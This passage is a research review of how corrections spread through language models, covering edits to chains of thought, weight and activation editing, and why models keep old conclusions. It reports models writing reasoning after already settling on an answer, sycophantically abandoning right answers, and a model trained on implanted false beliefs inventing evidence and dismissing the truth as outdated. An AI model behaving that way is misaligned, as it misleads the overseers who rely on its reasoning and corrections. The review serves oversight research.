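The answer line mattered far more than the reasoning, even when models had written the reasoning themselves. Qwen2.5-3B followed a wrong answer line 69% of the time when it had written the reasoning, about as often as when the reasoning came from elsewhere.

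Larger models usually followed a wrong line less often. In the main tests, Qwen2.5-7B followed it every time, Qwen3-14B 48% of the time, Phi-4 (14 billion weights) 30% and Qwen2.5-32B 1%. The position of the wrong answer also mattered. In a separate run, Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the reasoning, but 2% when it came in a header before the question.

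Qwen2.5-3B still seems to have needed its reasoning steps to find the answer. Garcia also stopped the model after each step and asked for an answer. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could answer only 3.5% after the first step. Once an answer was written down, the model seems to have relied mostly on that.

Among the other experiments, the objection has little bearing on the chemistry rubrics or the fact-checking lists, because neither contains a final answer for the model to copy. It could affect the table queries, which end in "=True" or "=False", and some program traces, where the last value can be close to the final output.

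Jia and Mu deleted everything after the altered step, which normally removed the original answer line. But some of their false claims in words stated a wrong answer that a model could copy, for example by asserting that a particular option was clearly correct. Copying can't easily explain the 64.5% error propagation in difficult arithmetic, where the researchers changed a number or an operation partway through the calculation.

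Copying is itself a problem for an overseer. An overseer who corrects the steps but leaves the old answer at the end recreates the top right cell of the table, where a model with good reasoning was right only 40% of the time. In an event plan, this could mean changing the headcount and the calculation but leaving a final line that says to book hall A. The diffusion models that Liao and Li tested had the opposite problem. They tended to rebuild their old answer from the reasoning they had kept. An overseer therefore has good reason to delete both the old conclusion and the reasoning that led to it.

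### Finding the steps that matter

An overseer who wants to change a conclusion has to decide which lines to edit, because many lines in a long chain of thought have almost no effect on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* by slightly altering the numbers in a step and checking how much the model's probability of giving its original answer changed.

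They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. The second measurement was necessary because a step can appear unimportant when earlier steps already contain the same information. A step's score was the average size of the two changes:

score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

On a set of competition math problems, over 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less, meaning that altering them barely changed the probability of the answer. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of the steps was removed.

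The steps where a model checks its own work could be among those that have little effect on its answer. In one example, Zhao and colleagues changed numbers earlier in the reasoning but left a later, correct check in place. The model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. An overseer who adds a correct statement after a series of wrong ones may also get a wrong answer.

An edit may also come after the model has settled on its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, estimated when this happened by reading the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal layers. They compared this with when the written reasoning first stated the answer. Across nine models, the two agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps. In the most common mismatch, the model had apparently settled on an answer but kept writing what looked like reasoning.

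Replacing the text of those later steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing other steps lowered it more. An overseer who edited a later step would probably be too late to affect the answer. The estimate tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model has settled on a wrong one, which is the case an overseer would most want to catch.

People also find it hard to tell which steps depend on which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on simple math problems. To test which earlier sentences affected a later one, the researchers removed them one at a time and asked the model to rewrite the later sentence. Participants saw four of the earlier sentences and had to choose the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the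 time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

One question involved a man who runs 60-meter sprints, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing the earlier sentence that gave the distance made no difference, presumably because the distance was also in the original problem. The later sentence depended instead on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model moved on to something else.

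This example also shows why the result may sound worse than it is. The test measured what led the model to write a particular sentence next, which can differ from what makes the sentence true. Most readers could see that if someone corrected the length of a sprint, the sentence about 60 meters would have to change. But they can't reliably predict whether editing a given line will make the model change that sentence.

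Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, found a similar mismatch without relying on readers' guesses. They mapped which earlier steps each step in a chain of thought drew on, according to the text. For one model, QwQ-32B, they compared this map with a measure of how much each step's wording changed when the model couldn't read an earlier step. The measure did not predict the links in the text significantly better than assuming that each step depended on the steps nearest to it.

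The maps also show that many errors never reach the answer. In the reasoning models that Lee and colleagues studied, only 14.4% of wrong steps led to a wrong final answer. Another 79.6% had no connection to the answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning, and the remaining 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still correct. An overseer who corrected every wrong step would therefore mostly be correcting steps that didn't affect the answer.

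## How far does a correction spread when it is written into weights or activations?

A correction in the context lasts only as long as the context or the notes the agent makes from it. A lasting change, such as the larger capacity of hall A, may be worth training into the model's weights instead. Since 2023, researchers who edit weights have tested whether a model also updates what follows from a changed fact, and their experiments are the longest record of how far a correction spreads.

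### Changing one fact

Editing methods usually treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Prince, sibling, Tyka Nelson). Kevin Meng and colleagues published one of the best-known methods, ROME, in 2022. It is a "locate-and-edit" method, because it first finds a layer of the network where the model seems to look up facts about the subject. In that layer, a weight matrix W turns an input vector k, which represents the subject, into an output Wk, which carries what the model has stored about it. ROME searches for an output v that would make the model give the new object, then alters the matrix so that k produces v. For any input x, the result is:

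new output = Wx + (v − Wk)(w · x)

The dot product of the vector w with x equals 1 for the edited subject, so the output becomes v. For an unrelated subject, the product is close to 0 and the output hardly changes. A later method, MEMIT, extends this to many facts and several layers.

The design protects unrelated facts, but it may also stop the edit from spreading, because questions about a consequence often have a different subject, whose vector doesn't match w.

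### The tests from 2023

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test called RippleEdits to measure this. One of its edits adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince. The test then covers six kinds of related fact:

| Type | What the researchers check | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Nicholas's siblings | now include Prince |
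| Compositionality I | Professions of Prince's siblings | now include Nicholas's |
| Compositionality II | Siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | now include Nicholas |
| Subject aliasing | Siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | now include Nicholas |
| Preservation | Prince's other siblings | still include Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | unchanged |

The first four types detect stale conclusions, and the last two detect over-revision. The researchers counted an edit only if the model could repeat the new fact afterwards, and a question only if the model had known the relevant facts beforehand. A wrong answer therefore usually meant that the model had failed to propagate the edit.

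Across three editing methods and several models, average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. Models almost always applied the edit when the subject was called by another name, but they did much worse on logical consequences. When the ROME method was used to edit GPT-J, accuracy on these consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have more facts connected to them.

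Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights. When Cohen and colleagues began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 82.5% on the random subjects, compared with 48.7% after a ROME edit.

In a sample of LLaMA's errors after ROME edits, the model repeated the answer it had given before the edit 20.5% of the time. In 45% of the errors it gave no real answer, writing something like "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong or irrelevant one. So the edits often changed the model's answers about related facts without making them correct.

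MQuAKE, from Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tests longer chains. One question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and worked for Pixar. The researchers then change the creator to James Watt, who worked for the University of Glasgow, and move the university to Beijing, so the answer should be Beijing. These are the results for GPT-J:

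| | Repeated the edited fact | Answered the multi-hop question | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The better a method was at inserting the fact, the worse the edited model did on the multi-hop questions, although the differences in the middle column are small. Even these scores reflect lenient grading, since a model got credit if it answered any one of three wordings correctly. Hase and colleagues found a more extreme version of the same pattern in the artificial world they built.

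Zhong and colleagues also tried storing the edits as sentences instead of changing the weights. In their system, MeLLo, the model splits a question into smaller ones and drafts an answer to each. The software looks up the stored edit closest to each smaller question, and the model changes its draft if the edit contradicts it. MeLLo raised GPT-J's accuracy to 38.9%. When the store held the edits for 3,000 questions instead of one, accuracy fell to 14.2%, partly because the software had more chances to look up the wrong edit.

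### Methods that try to spread the edit

These early methods aimed at the edited fact and left the consequences to the model. Newer ones deal with the consequences directly.

In *PropMEND* (2025), Liu, Durrett and Choi train a second network to improve the edit. This network takes the weight update that ordinary training on the new fact would produce and alters it before it reaches the model. MEND, an older method, works the same way, but its second network learns from practice edits after which the model must answer rewordings of the edited fact. In PropMEND, the edited model must answer questions about the consequences. The second network learns to minimize

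−(1/P) Σ log p(aᵢ | qᵢ)

where qᵢ and aᵢ are the P practice questions and their answers, and p is the probability that the edited model gives. This choice of practice questions made most of the difference. When the researchers switched one version of PropMEND back to rewordings, its accuracy on consequences fell from 56.7% to 10.6%.

They also found that RippleEdits can overstate how well an editing method works, because in 31.9% of its questions about related facts, the answer appears word for word in the edit. Training a small model on the new fact raised its accuracy on those questions from 11.6% to 76.0%, but its accuracy on the rest fell from 9.2% to 7.8%. PropMEND raised accuracy on the rest to 22.4%, the same as putting the fact in the context.

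For a cleaner test, Liu and colleagues invented people and connected them to real things. For example, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and the model has to name the currency of the country where he was born. The questions could involve real things (such as countries) and relations (such as currency) that the second network had practiced on, or new ones. The edited model had 1.5 billion weights:

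| | Both familiar | New things | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Best other weight edit | 16.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 11.2% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| PropMEND, scaled up | 98.5% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 17.8% |
| Fact in the context | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 51.9% |

The scaled-up version made the second network about 20 times larger and used 30,000 practice examples instead of 4,000. This almost solved the familiar cases but did not help when both parts were new. The second network seems to have learned how to handle particular relations rather than a general way to carry a fact through to its consequences. Performance dropped much less on unfamiliar questions when a model read the fact in its context.

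*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that identifies the facts that depend on an edit before making it, then edits those too. The software searches a large database of facts for patterns, such as that people usually have the nationality of the country where they were born. This yields 3,120 candidate rules, and a language model judges which of them hold generally. Suppose a developer changes Alice's father to a man named Carol. One rule is that the father's spouse is the mother, so the software queries the model for Carol's spouse. If the model outputs "Mary", the software edits both facts, making Carol Alice's father and Mary her mother.

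Using MEMIT to edit Llama-3-8B, ChainEdit raised accuracy on logical consequences from 18.6% to 58.7%. Accuracy on questions that combined the edit with other facts rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%, though the gain was larger with ordinary fine-tuning instead of MEMIT. The rules help with the dependent facts they cover, but the model still has to infer the others. If the model is wrong about Carol's spouse, ChainEdit will also write that mistake into the weights as a new fact.

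Rules can't always determine what else should change. If Alice and Bob become siblings, they should have the same father, but either Alice's father or Bob's could change. Dong and colleagues store both possibilities and leave the choice to the user or to other software. Hase and colleagues raised the same problem using the example of Obama and Trudeau becoming compatriots.

### Why an edit can miss the next step

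Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, looked for the cause inside the model. When a model directly answers a question such as "What is the capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of?", its early layers find the country and its later layers find the capital. ROME edits early layers, so an edit to the country's capital has no effect when the model looks up the capital in later layers. Another method, WISE, edits late layers, so an edit to Mathews's citizenship comes after the model has already used the old one. In tests, ROME did worse when the edited fact came second in the chain, and WISE did worse when it came first.

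The CaKE method trains the model on short exercises that require the new fact at different points in its processing. If PersonX is now a citizen of Japan, one exercise has PersonX wearing green and other people wearing other colors, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green. In another, a book covers Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must give the page that covers PersonX's country. The exercises don't include the final test questions, so the model can't just memorize the answers.

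On MQuAKE, Llama-3-8B answered 57.3% of multi-hop questions correctly after CaKE, compared with 17.6% after ROME and 27.6% after plain fine-tuning on the new facts. CaKE's lead over plain fine-tuning was smaller with a 70-billion-weight Llama, 65.4% to 53.2%. Yao and colleagues also report that CaKE beats MeLLo, but MeLLo scored only 16.1% in their test, far below what Zhong and colleagues got from it with an older model. The comparison between weights and stored text therefore depends a lot on who sets it up. All of these edits concern simple facts, and CaKE has no exercises for consequences that require a calculation, such as the number of buses needed for 260 people.

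### Spreading an edit without damaging its neighbors

An edit that spreads further may also change facts that should stay the same. For each edit, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) listed nearby facts that should change and nearby facts that shouldn't. On average across five editing methods on GPT-J, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same changed too.

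The two problems are linked because one change to a weight matrix has to serve all the facts at once. If two facts have similar input vectors, it is hard to give them very different outputs. And if a fact that should change resembles one that shouldn't, a large change to the first will probably disturb the second. The researchers' method, JNO, therefore chooses the new outputs together, by minimizing

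Σ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

Here kᵢ is the input vector for a fact that should change, vᵢ is its planned output and oᵢ is its new answer. The first term is small when the planned outputs produce the new answers. The second penalizes large changes, with a heavier penalty (dᵢ) for facts that closely resemble one that should stay. The third penalizes very different outputs for facts with similar inputs (large sᵢⱼ). The numbers α and β set the strength of the two penalties.

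Before changing any weights, JNO checks whether the planned outputs would give the right answers. If too many wouldn't, it refuses the edit. These are the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on RippleEdits:

| | Best earlier method | JNO, all edits made | JNO, risky edits refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 99.2% | 98.9% | 96.2% |
| Logical consequences | 63.1% | 66.4% | 72.1% |
| Combined with other facts | 49.3% | 52.5% | 58.2% |
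| Other names for the subject | 68.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Other facts about the subject | 58.7% | 66.5% | 72.4% |
| Other answers to the same question | 49.7% | 57.2% | 63.8% |

The first column shows the best earlier method for each row, so no single earlier method did this well overall. JNO refused 3.7% of the edits, and Huang and colleagues included the refused edits in the scores. Refusing so few edits helped a surprising amount, perhaps because the edits accumulated in the same model, where a bad one could harm facts from other tests.

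The researchers gave every method the same generated list of related facts to edit, so much of the propagation had already happened before the comparison began. This may be why plain MEMIT scored 58.3% on logical consequences here and 18.6% in the ChainEdit study. JNO is better at fitting a known set of changes into the weights, but it relies on rules and prompts to identify them, much as ChainEdit does.

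### Training on documents about the fact

Developers can also have a model generate the consequences of a fact and then train it on them. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) starts with trusted statements or new information and has the model write statements that follow from or contradict them. One consequence of the false seed statement "Country music originated in the United Kingdom" is that the UK is famous for country music. The goal, which resembles AGM's condition K = Cn(K), is that if the model gives a high probability to P, and P implies Q, it should also give a high probability to Q. The method doesn't need a database of rules, but it can only train the model on consequences the model generates.

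Synthetic document finetuning is a larger version of this idea. Safety researchers use it to give models false beliefs, for example to see how a model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents for each false fact, along with as many ordinary web pages. To test how deeply the model believed that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these tasks mentioned the false temperature.

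The trained models used the false facts in such tasks, and so did models given only a persuasive prompt. AlphaEdit, a locate-and-edit method, did poorly. When another model argued against the false facts for four turns, prompted models often gave them up, while trained models usually defended them.

Training worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated it. A correction can therefore affect a model's answers in one kind of task and not in another.

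These documents also spelled out some of the fact's consequences, so the model didn't have to infer all of them. Slocum and colleagues began each set with a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, partly to settle questions such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of a year. To use this method for hall A, a developer would have to decide in advance how a larger hall would affect its price and fire exits.

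Training on a new set of documents for every fact is expensive. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, with each fact in a marked part of the prompt, so that it would treat any fact placed there as its own knowledge. On facts it hadn't trained on, the model answered 9% of simple questions this way before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after 10,000. The model was still easier to talk out of a belief than one trained on that fact alone.

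The original model often used the facts but said that they came from the prompt, which the researchers counted as a failure, so the 9% understates how often it used them. Naming the source helps an overseer see which conclusions depend on the correction. The trained model sometimes invented supporting evidence and dismissed the truth as outdated, which is much worse. If an overseer put a mistaken correction in the marked part of the prompt, this model would probably defend it.

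### Changing activations

A change to a model's activations can also carry through to the next step of an answer. Yao and colleagues gave models a sentence about the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. They then replaced the model's internal representation of France with one of China, which should change the answer to the renminbi. Replacements like this worked 85% of the time in Llama-3-8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also changed activations in their chains of invented facts, and this usually worked. In both cases the researchers knew exactly which value to replace. Jia and Mu tried to steer how a model responded to errors in general, and they could hardly change the outcome.

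An overseer can't read activations, so *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) edits a description of them instead. One network describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds an activation from a description. The last paragraph of each description predicts what the model will write next. *VERS* replaces this paragraph, rebuilds activations from both the old and the new description, and adds the difference to the model's actual activation. Adding only the difference matters because the rebuilt activations are rough copies, which captured about 30% of the variation in the originals on reasoning text.

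To test single edits, Vitenko took 200 correct solutions to math problems by Qwen3-1.7B and chose two paragraph breaks in each, one before an ordinary paragraph and one before a paragraph that began with "Wait". After one small edit, the model wrote 60 more tokens. The table gives the share of cases in which its next paragraph opened by expressing doubt:

| Added to the activation | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
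|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting that the solution continues | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random change of the same size | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit had the intended effect, and a random change of the same size did not. But the test covers only the start of the next paragraph, so it doesn't show whether anything later in the solution changed. The edits also altered the model's tendency to check its work rather than a fact it was relying on.

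Reducing doubt can also remove useful checks. In one solution, the model calculated an area as 624 when the problem gave it as 288, then began its next paragraph by pointing out the contradiction. When Vitenko combined 35 edits that discouraged doubt and applied the combined edit throughout the model's reasoning, accuracy on competition problems fell by 3 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model's size.

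### What carries over to a correction in the context

The problem with layers is specific to weight edits. A model can use a correction in its context at any point, and an agent can write out each step and use the result in the next. Written reasoning helped even the edited models in MQuAKE, although it didn't fully restore their original accuracy.

The good results for facts given in the context apply less well to mid-task corrections than they seem to. In those tests, the model read the new fact and then a question, without having done any work based on the old fact, so the results show how well it can derive a consequence for the first time. An agent corrected partway through a task has already derived consequences from the mistake, and they are still in its context and files. Neither RippleEdits nor MQuAKE measures whether a model would go back and replace them.

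One failure also affects corrections that an agent stores as text. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a stored edit that names a new US president. When a user asks where the First Lady was born, the model first generates the sub-question "Who is the First Lady?" That question doesn't closely match the stored sentence about the president, so the system misses the edit and the model answers from its old knowledge. An event agent could make the same mistake if it records "attendance is now 260" in its notes and later checks only whether the bus order is ready to send.

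Their remedy is to look for relevant edits before the model splits up the question, so that it can choose smaller questions that match them. With Llama-3-8B and all the edits in the store, this method answered 55.2% of multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 14.3% for MeLLo. The model followed the correct chain of facts in only 44.8% of cases, so it reached some of its right answers without following that chain.

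PropMEND's results also suggest a risk in training agents to handle corrections. Its second network did very well on the relations it was trained on but poorly on new ones, even after far more training. An agent that has learned to update totals and bookings after a change in headcount might still fail to update whatever depended on a corrected legal assumption.

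## Why do old conclusions survive a correction?

Suppose an overseer tells the event agent that 260 people will attend, and the agent still keeps hall A. This could happen for at least six reasons. Each implies a different remedy, so the best evidence for a given reason comes from experiments that try its remedy and check whether the failure goes away.

| Why the agent keeps hall A | What should help |
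|---|---|
| The correction was vague or wrong | A clearer correction |
| Its old conclusions are still in the context and it reads them again | Removing them |
| It reaches its answer by a route that skips the corrected figure | Making it calculate from that figure |
| It doubts the correction | Confirming who sent it, or giving reasons |
| Working out the new plan is too hard | A tool or a stronger model |
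| Internally, it still treats the old claim as true | Changing its internal state |

### Was the feedback poor?

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with feedback that was about as good as the researchers could make it. When a solver model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer and sometimes a full worked solution, explained the error. Software masked the final answer if the feedback gave it away. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds, and could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and the nine tests covered math, science, general knowledge and multiplication.

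For each test, the researchers estimated a target accuracy, the score a solver would get if it used all the feedback it received. The solvers improved quickly for two to four rounds, then leveled off below the target. Even the best solvers fell short of it by 15–25% on competition math (AIME) and by 3–8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

Poor feedback explains some of the failures, but not all of them. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that never repeated a wrong answer would get every question right by its fourth attempt, even without explanations. Maverick finished at about 86% when told only that its answers were wrong. On multiple-choice tests, solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options.

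OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the problems that Claude never solved by the cause of the failure. Its labels matched people's on 96% of a sample. In each cell, the first figure is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the second is for the same model with extended thinking:

| | Did not use good feedback | Feedback was poor | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPQA | 100% / 85.7% | 0% / 14.3% | 0% / 0% |
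| TriviaQA | 72.4% / 71.7% | 25.0% / 28.3% | 2.6% / 0% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% / 62.8% | 28.0% / 30.8% | 7.4% / 6.4% |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so its 100% covers only a handful of failures. The label also doesn't explain why a solver failed to use the feedback. In one case, Llama 4 Scout named wheat as the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback hinted that a different crop came first and suggested checking the history. The solver chose wheat again and defended it at greater length, but the hint had given it little information. An overseer who writes "260, not 200" supplies the new figure, which should be easier to use.

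In the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers also looked for causes of this resistance and ruled out three:

- Confidence: the probability a solver gave its first answer did not predict how much it later improved.
- Familiarity: solvers did about as well on questions about obscure subjects as on those about subjects with many Wikipedia readers.
- Complexity: Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication.

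The complexity test is the weakest of these because it compared two versions of one task, and the model could barely do either at the start (2.2% and 0.9% correct).

These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and a newer study is more encouraging. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted small errors, such as a reversed condition in code, in answers to 500 hard questions. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the 2,000 altered answers with feedback and 86.3% without, so the feedback added about nine points. On complaints from real conversations, it resolved 89% with feedback and 70% without, although the automatic grader agreed only weakly with people on those cases. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% of the planted errors with feedback and 42.7% without.

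The two studies don't show that newer models have overcome the problem, because the tasks were too different. Gemini was repairing small errors in another model's answers, so it had no earlier attempts of its own in view and usually little else to change. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that grading can hide successful corrections. In real conversations where Gemini fixed the problem only when it had the feedback, a judge model preferred the fixed answer 34% of the time. *Feedback Friction* mostly avoids this grading error because it scored answers against known solutions.

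### Are the old conclusions still in view?

A correction sent as a message leaves the old text in place, along with the model's internal representation of it. A standard language model computes this representation as it reads each word, and later words can draw on it but can't change it.

In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) measured how much a fact still influences a model's output after it has been corrected. Nine open models were given short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and had to complete a sentence confirming the day. A control version mentioned Thursday just as often, but as the day of a dinner. In eight of the nine models, the odds of Thursday over Monday were about 1.8 to 10 times higher after the correction than in the control. A model could show this effect and still favor Monday, so these figures are not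 error rates.

Ding then stopped parts of the model from reading the original statement. In six models, hiding it from the answer alone made no difference, because the old value had already affected how the model read the later text, including the correction. The old value stopped affecting the answer only when the statement was hidden from all the later text too. To remove its effect in those models, software would have to delete the old line and have the model reread everything after it.

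The old value can also regain influence as a conversation continues. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied eight models in conversations where a user changed a detail of a request. Right after the change, all eight depended more on the new mention of the detail than on the old one. Four turns later, half depended more on the old mention, and the other half showed no clear difference.

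These two studies measure influence inside the model. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested whether earlier text also stops a model from correcting its answer. Qwen3.5-27B had answered some multiple-choice questions wrongly, and then received a note with the right answer. This is how often it ended up with that answer:

| | Its old answer not shown | Its old reasoning and answer shown |
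|---|---|---|
| No note | 21.4% | 8.5% |
| Note giving the right answer | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| The same note with an explanation | 95.0% | 71.4% |

When the note gave no explanation, showing the model its old answer removed most of the note's benefit. Adding an explanation restored much of it. In a related test, where the original answers were right and the notes were misleading, seeing the old text helped the model keep the right answer about equally well whether the text was presented as its own work or someone else's. So the model seems to have followed the argument it could see, regardless of who wrote it. These results come from a single model, on questions it answered correctly only some of the time.

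*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations. In one, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP, then later asked for t-SNE instead. The model switched methods but kept a setting that only made sense for UMAP, which introduced a bug. A grader model found problems like this in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies. For the 96 replies with the most common kinds of problem, the researchers replaced the model's earlier messages with unrelated text of the same length and had the model answer again. The grader found none of the problems in the new replies.

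This suggests that the content of the old messages caused the problems, not the length of the context. But the researchers don't report how many of the problems would have gone away if GPT-5.2 had retried with the original messages, so the drop from 96 to zero probably overstates the effect.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the idea as an inequality. If U is everything the user has written and A is the model's earlier replies, then on average

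p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

This fits cases where the user reveals or changes the task bit by bit, but not every conversation. Huang and colleagues found that leaving out all earlier replies slightly lowered the quality of ordinary chats.

Telling a model to start over can also help, even when the old text remains. In a small test by Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Gemini 2.5 models made an assumption about an unclear request, which the user then corrected. The models succeeded 17.5% of the time after an ordinary correction, and 27.5% of the time when they were also told to discard their earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer. In the second case, the grader found no traces of the old assumption. This suggests that part of the problem was that the models patched their old answers instead of starting again. They still failed on most of the tasks,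 so patching doesn't explain all the failures.

### Does the model doubt the correction?

Wu and colleagues removed self-doubt on easier math by adding a note that confirmed who had sent the correction. If doubt matters more generally, a message's apparent source and tone should also affect whether a model follows it.

Ni's experiments included wrong notes on questions that Qwen3.5-27B otherwise answered reliably. Attributing a note to an authority instead of another participant raised the error rate by about 10 points, or about 25 when the note included a false argument. Confident wording raised it by 16 points compared with hesitant wording, or 27 with a false argument. An overseer could therefore make a correction more effective by writing "Attendance is 260" instead of "I think it might be 260", but the model would also be more likely to accept a mistaken correction worded that way.

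Models also differ in how they respond to being challenged. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven leading models and found that one reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without reworking anything. The models most affected by a flat contradiction were generally not the ones most affected by a challenge that offered no alternative. Doubt may therefore explain many of one model's failures and few of another's.

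### Does the model skip the corrected step, or fail to redo the work?

A model that accepts a correction may still not use it. In Somov and colleagues' work, models sometimes seemed to skip an edited program trace and work from the original program. A tool mostly fixed this. A model can fall back this way only when the original material is still available and leads to the old answer, so this would explain why an agent keeps hall A only if the agent goes back to the original request.

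Or the model may try to redo the work and fail. *Feedback Friction* has stronger evidence for this than its own complexity test suggests. Both Claude models reached nearly perfect accuracy on ordinary five-digit multiplication. On a version in base 16, no model got above 20% after ten rounds, even though the feedback could include every intermediate product and hide only the final sum. The solvers that learned from feedback on one task failed on the other, so a general unwillingness to accept feedback can't be the whole explanation. (GPT-4.1 mini's feedback was also worse in base 16, but the solvers fell short of the lower target that allowed for this.)

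Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern across writing, planning and coding tasks. When the user cleared up an ambiguity late, models succeeded on 69.3% of writing tasks, 37.5% of planning tasks and 24.4% of coding tasks. Traces of the old assumption were about twice as common in code as in writing. The researchers attribute this to the way an early assumption in code affects the data formats and the order of operations, so a local change can't remove it. Coding tasks may also be harder, which would lower the success rate but wouldn't by itself leave more traces.

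Difficulty also helps explain why a reminder often isn't enough. Wu and colleagues' note helped only partly on harder problems, and GPT-5.5 still made mistakes after Tack and colleagues restated the user's current conditions for it. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that telling models to correct false information in a math problem did not reliably stop it from spreading through their reasoning.

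### Does the model still hold the old claim internally?

A model might write "attendance is now 260" while its internal state still represents the old plan as sound. Yang and Jia (*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, 2025) looked for something like this in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They asked each model to name, for instance, a politician born in New York City. If it answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where she was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's own replies contradicted it. They then put the wrong answer back in the model's response and had the model continue from there.

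The models took back between 1.5% and 25.8% of these answers, depending on the model and the type of question. To find out why, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell right answers from wrong ones on other questions. The probe was poor at telling which of the models' own answers were right, but good at predicting which ones the model would take back. The researchers call what the probe measures the model's momentary belief. By that measure, a model could treat an answer as right just after writing it and still contradict it when asked separately.

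The researchers then tested whether this state caused the behavior. They took the average activations after right answers, subtracted the average after wrong ones, and called the difference v. At the last word of a new answer, they changed the activations h to

h′ = h ± αv

where α sets the strength. Pushing toward "wrong" made the models take back over 70% of all their answers, and pushing toward "right" reduced this to nearly zero. The method didn't make them better at recognizing mistakes, though. In one version of the test, Llama-3.1-8B took back 97.2% of its wrong answers, but about half of the answers it took back were right.

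Admitting a mistake also didn't guarantee a full repair. When the researchers applied the same push at an error in a math solution, Llama took back the step and reached the right answer in only 20% of cases.

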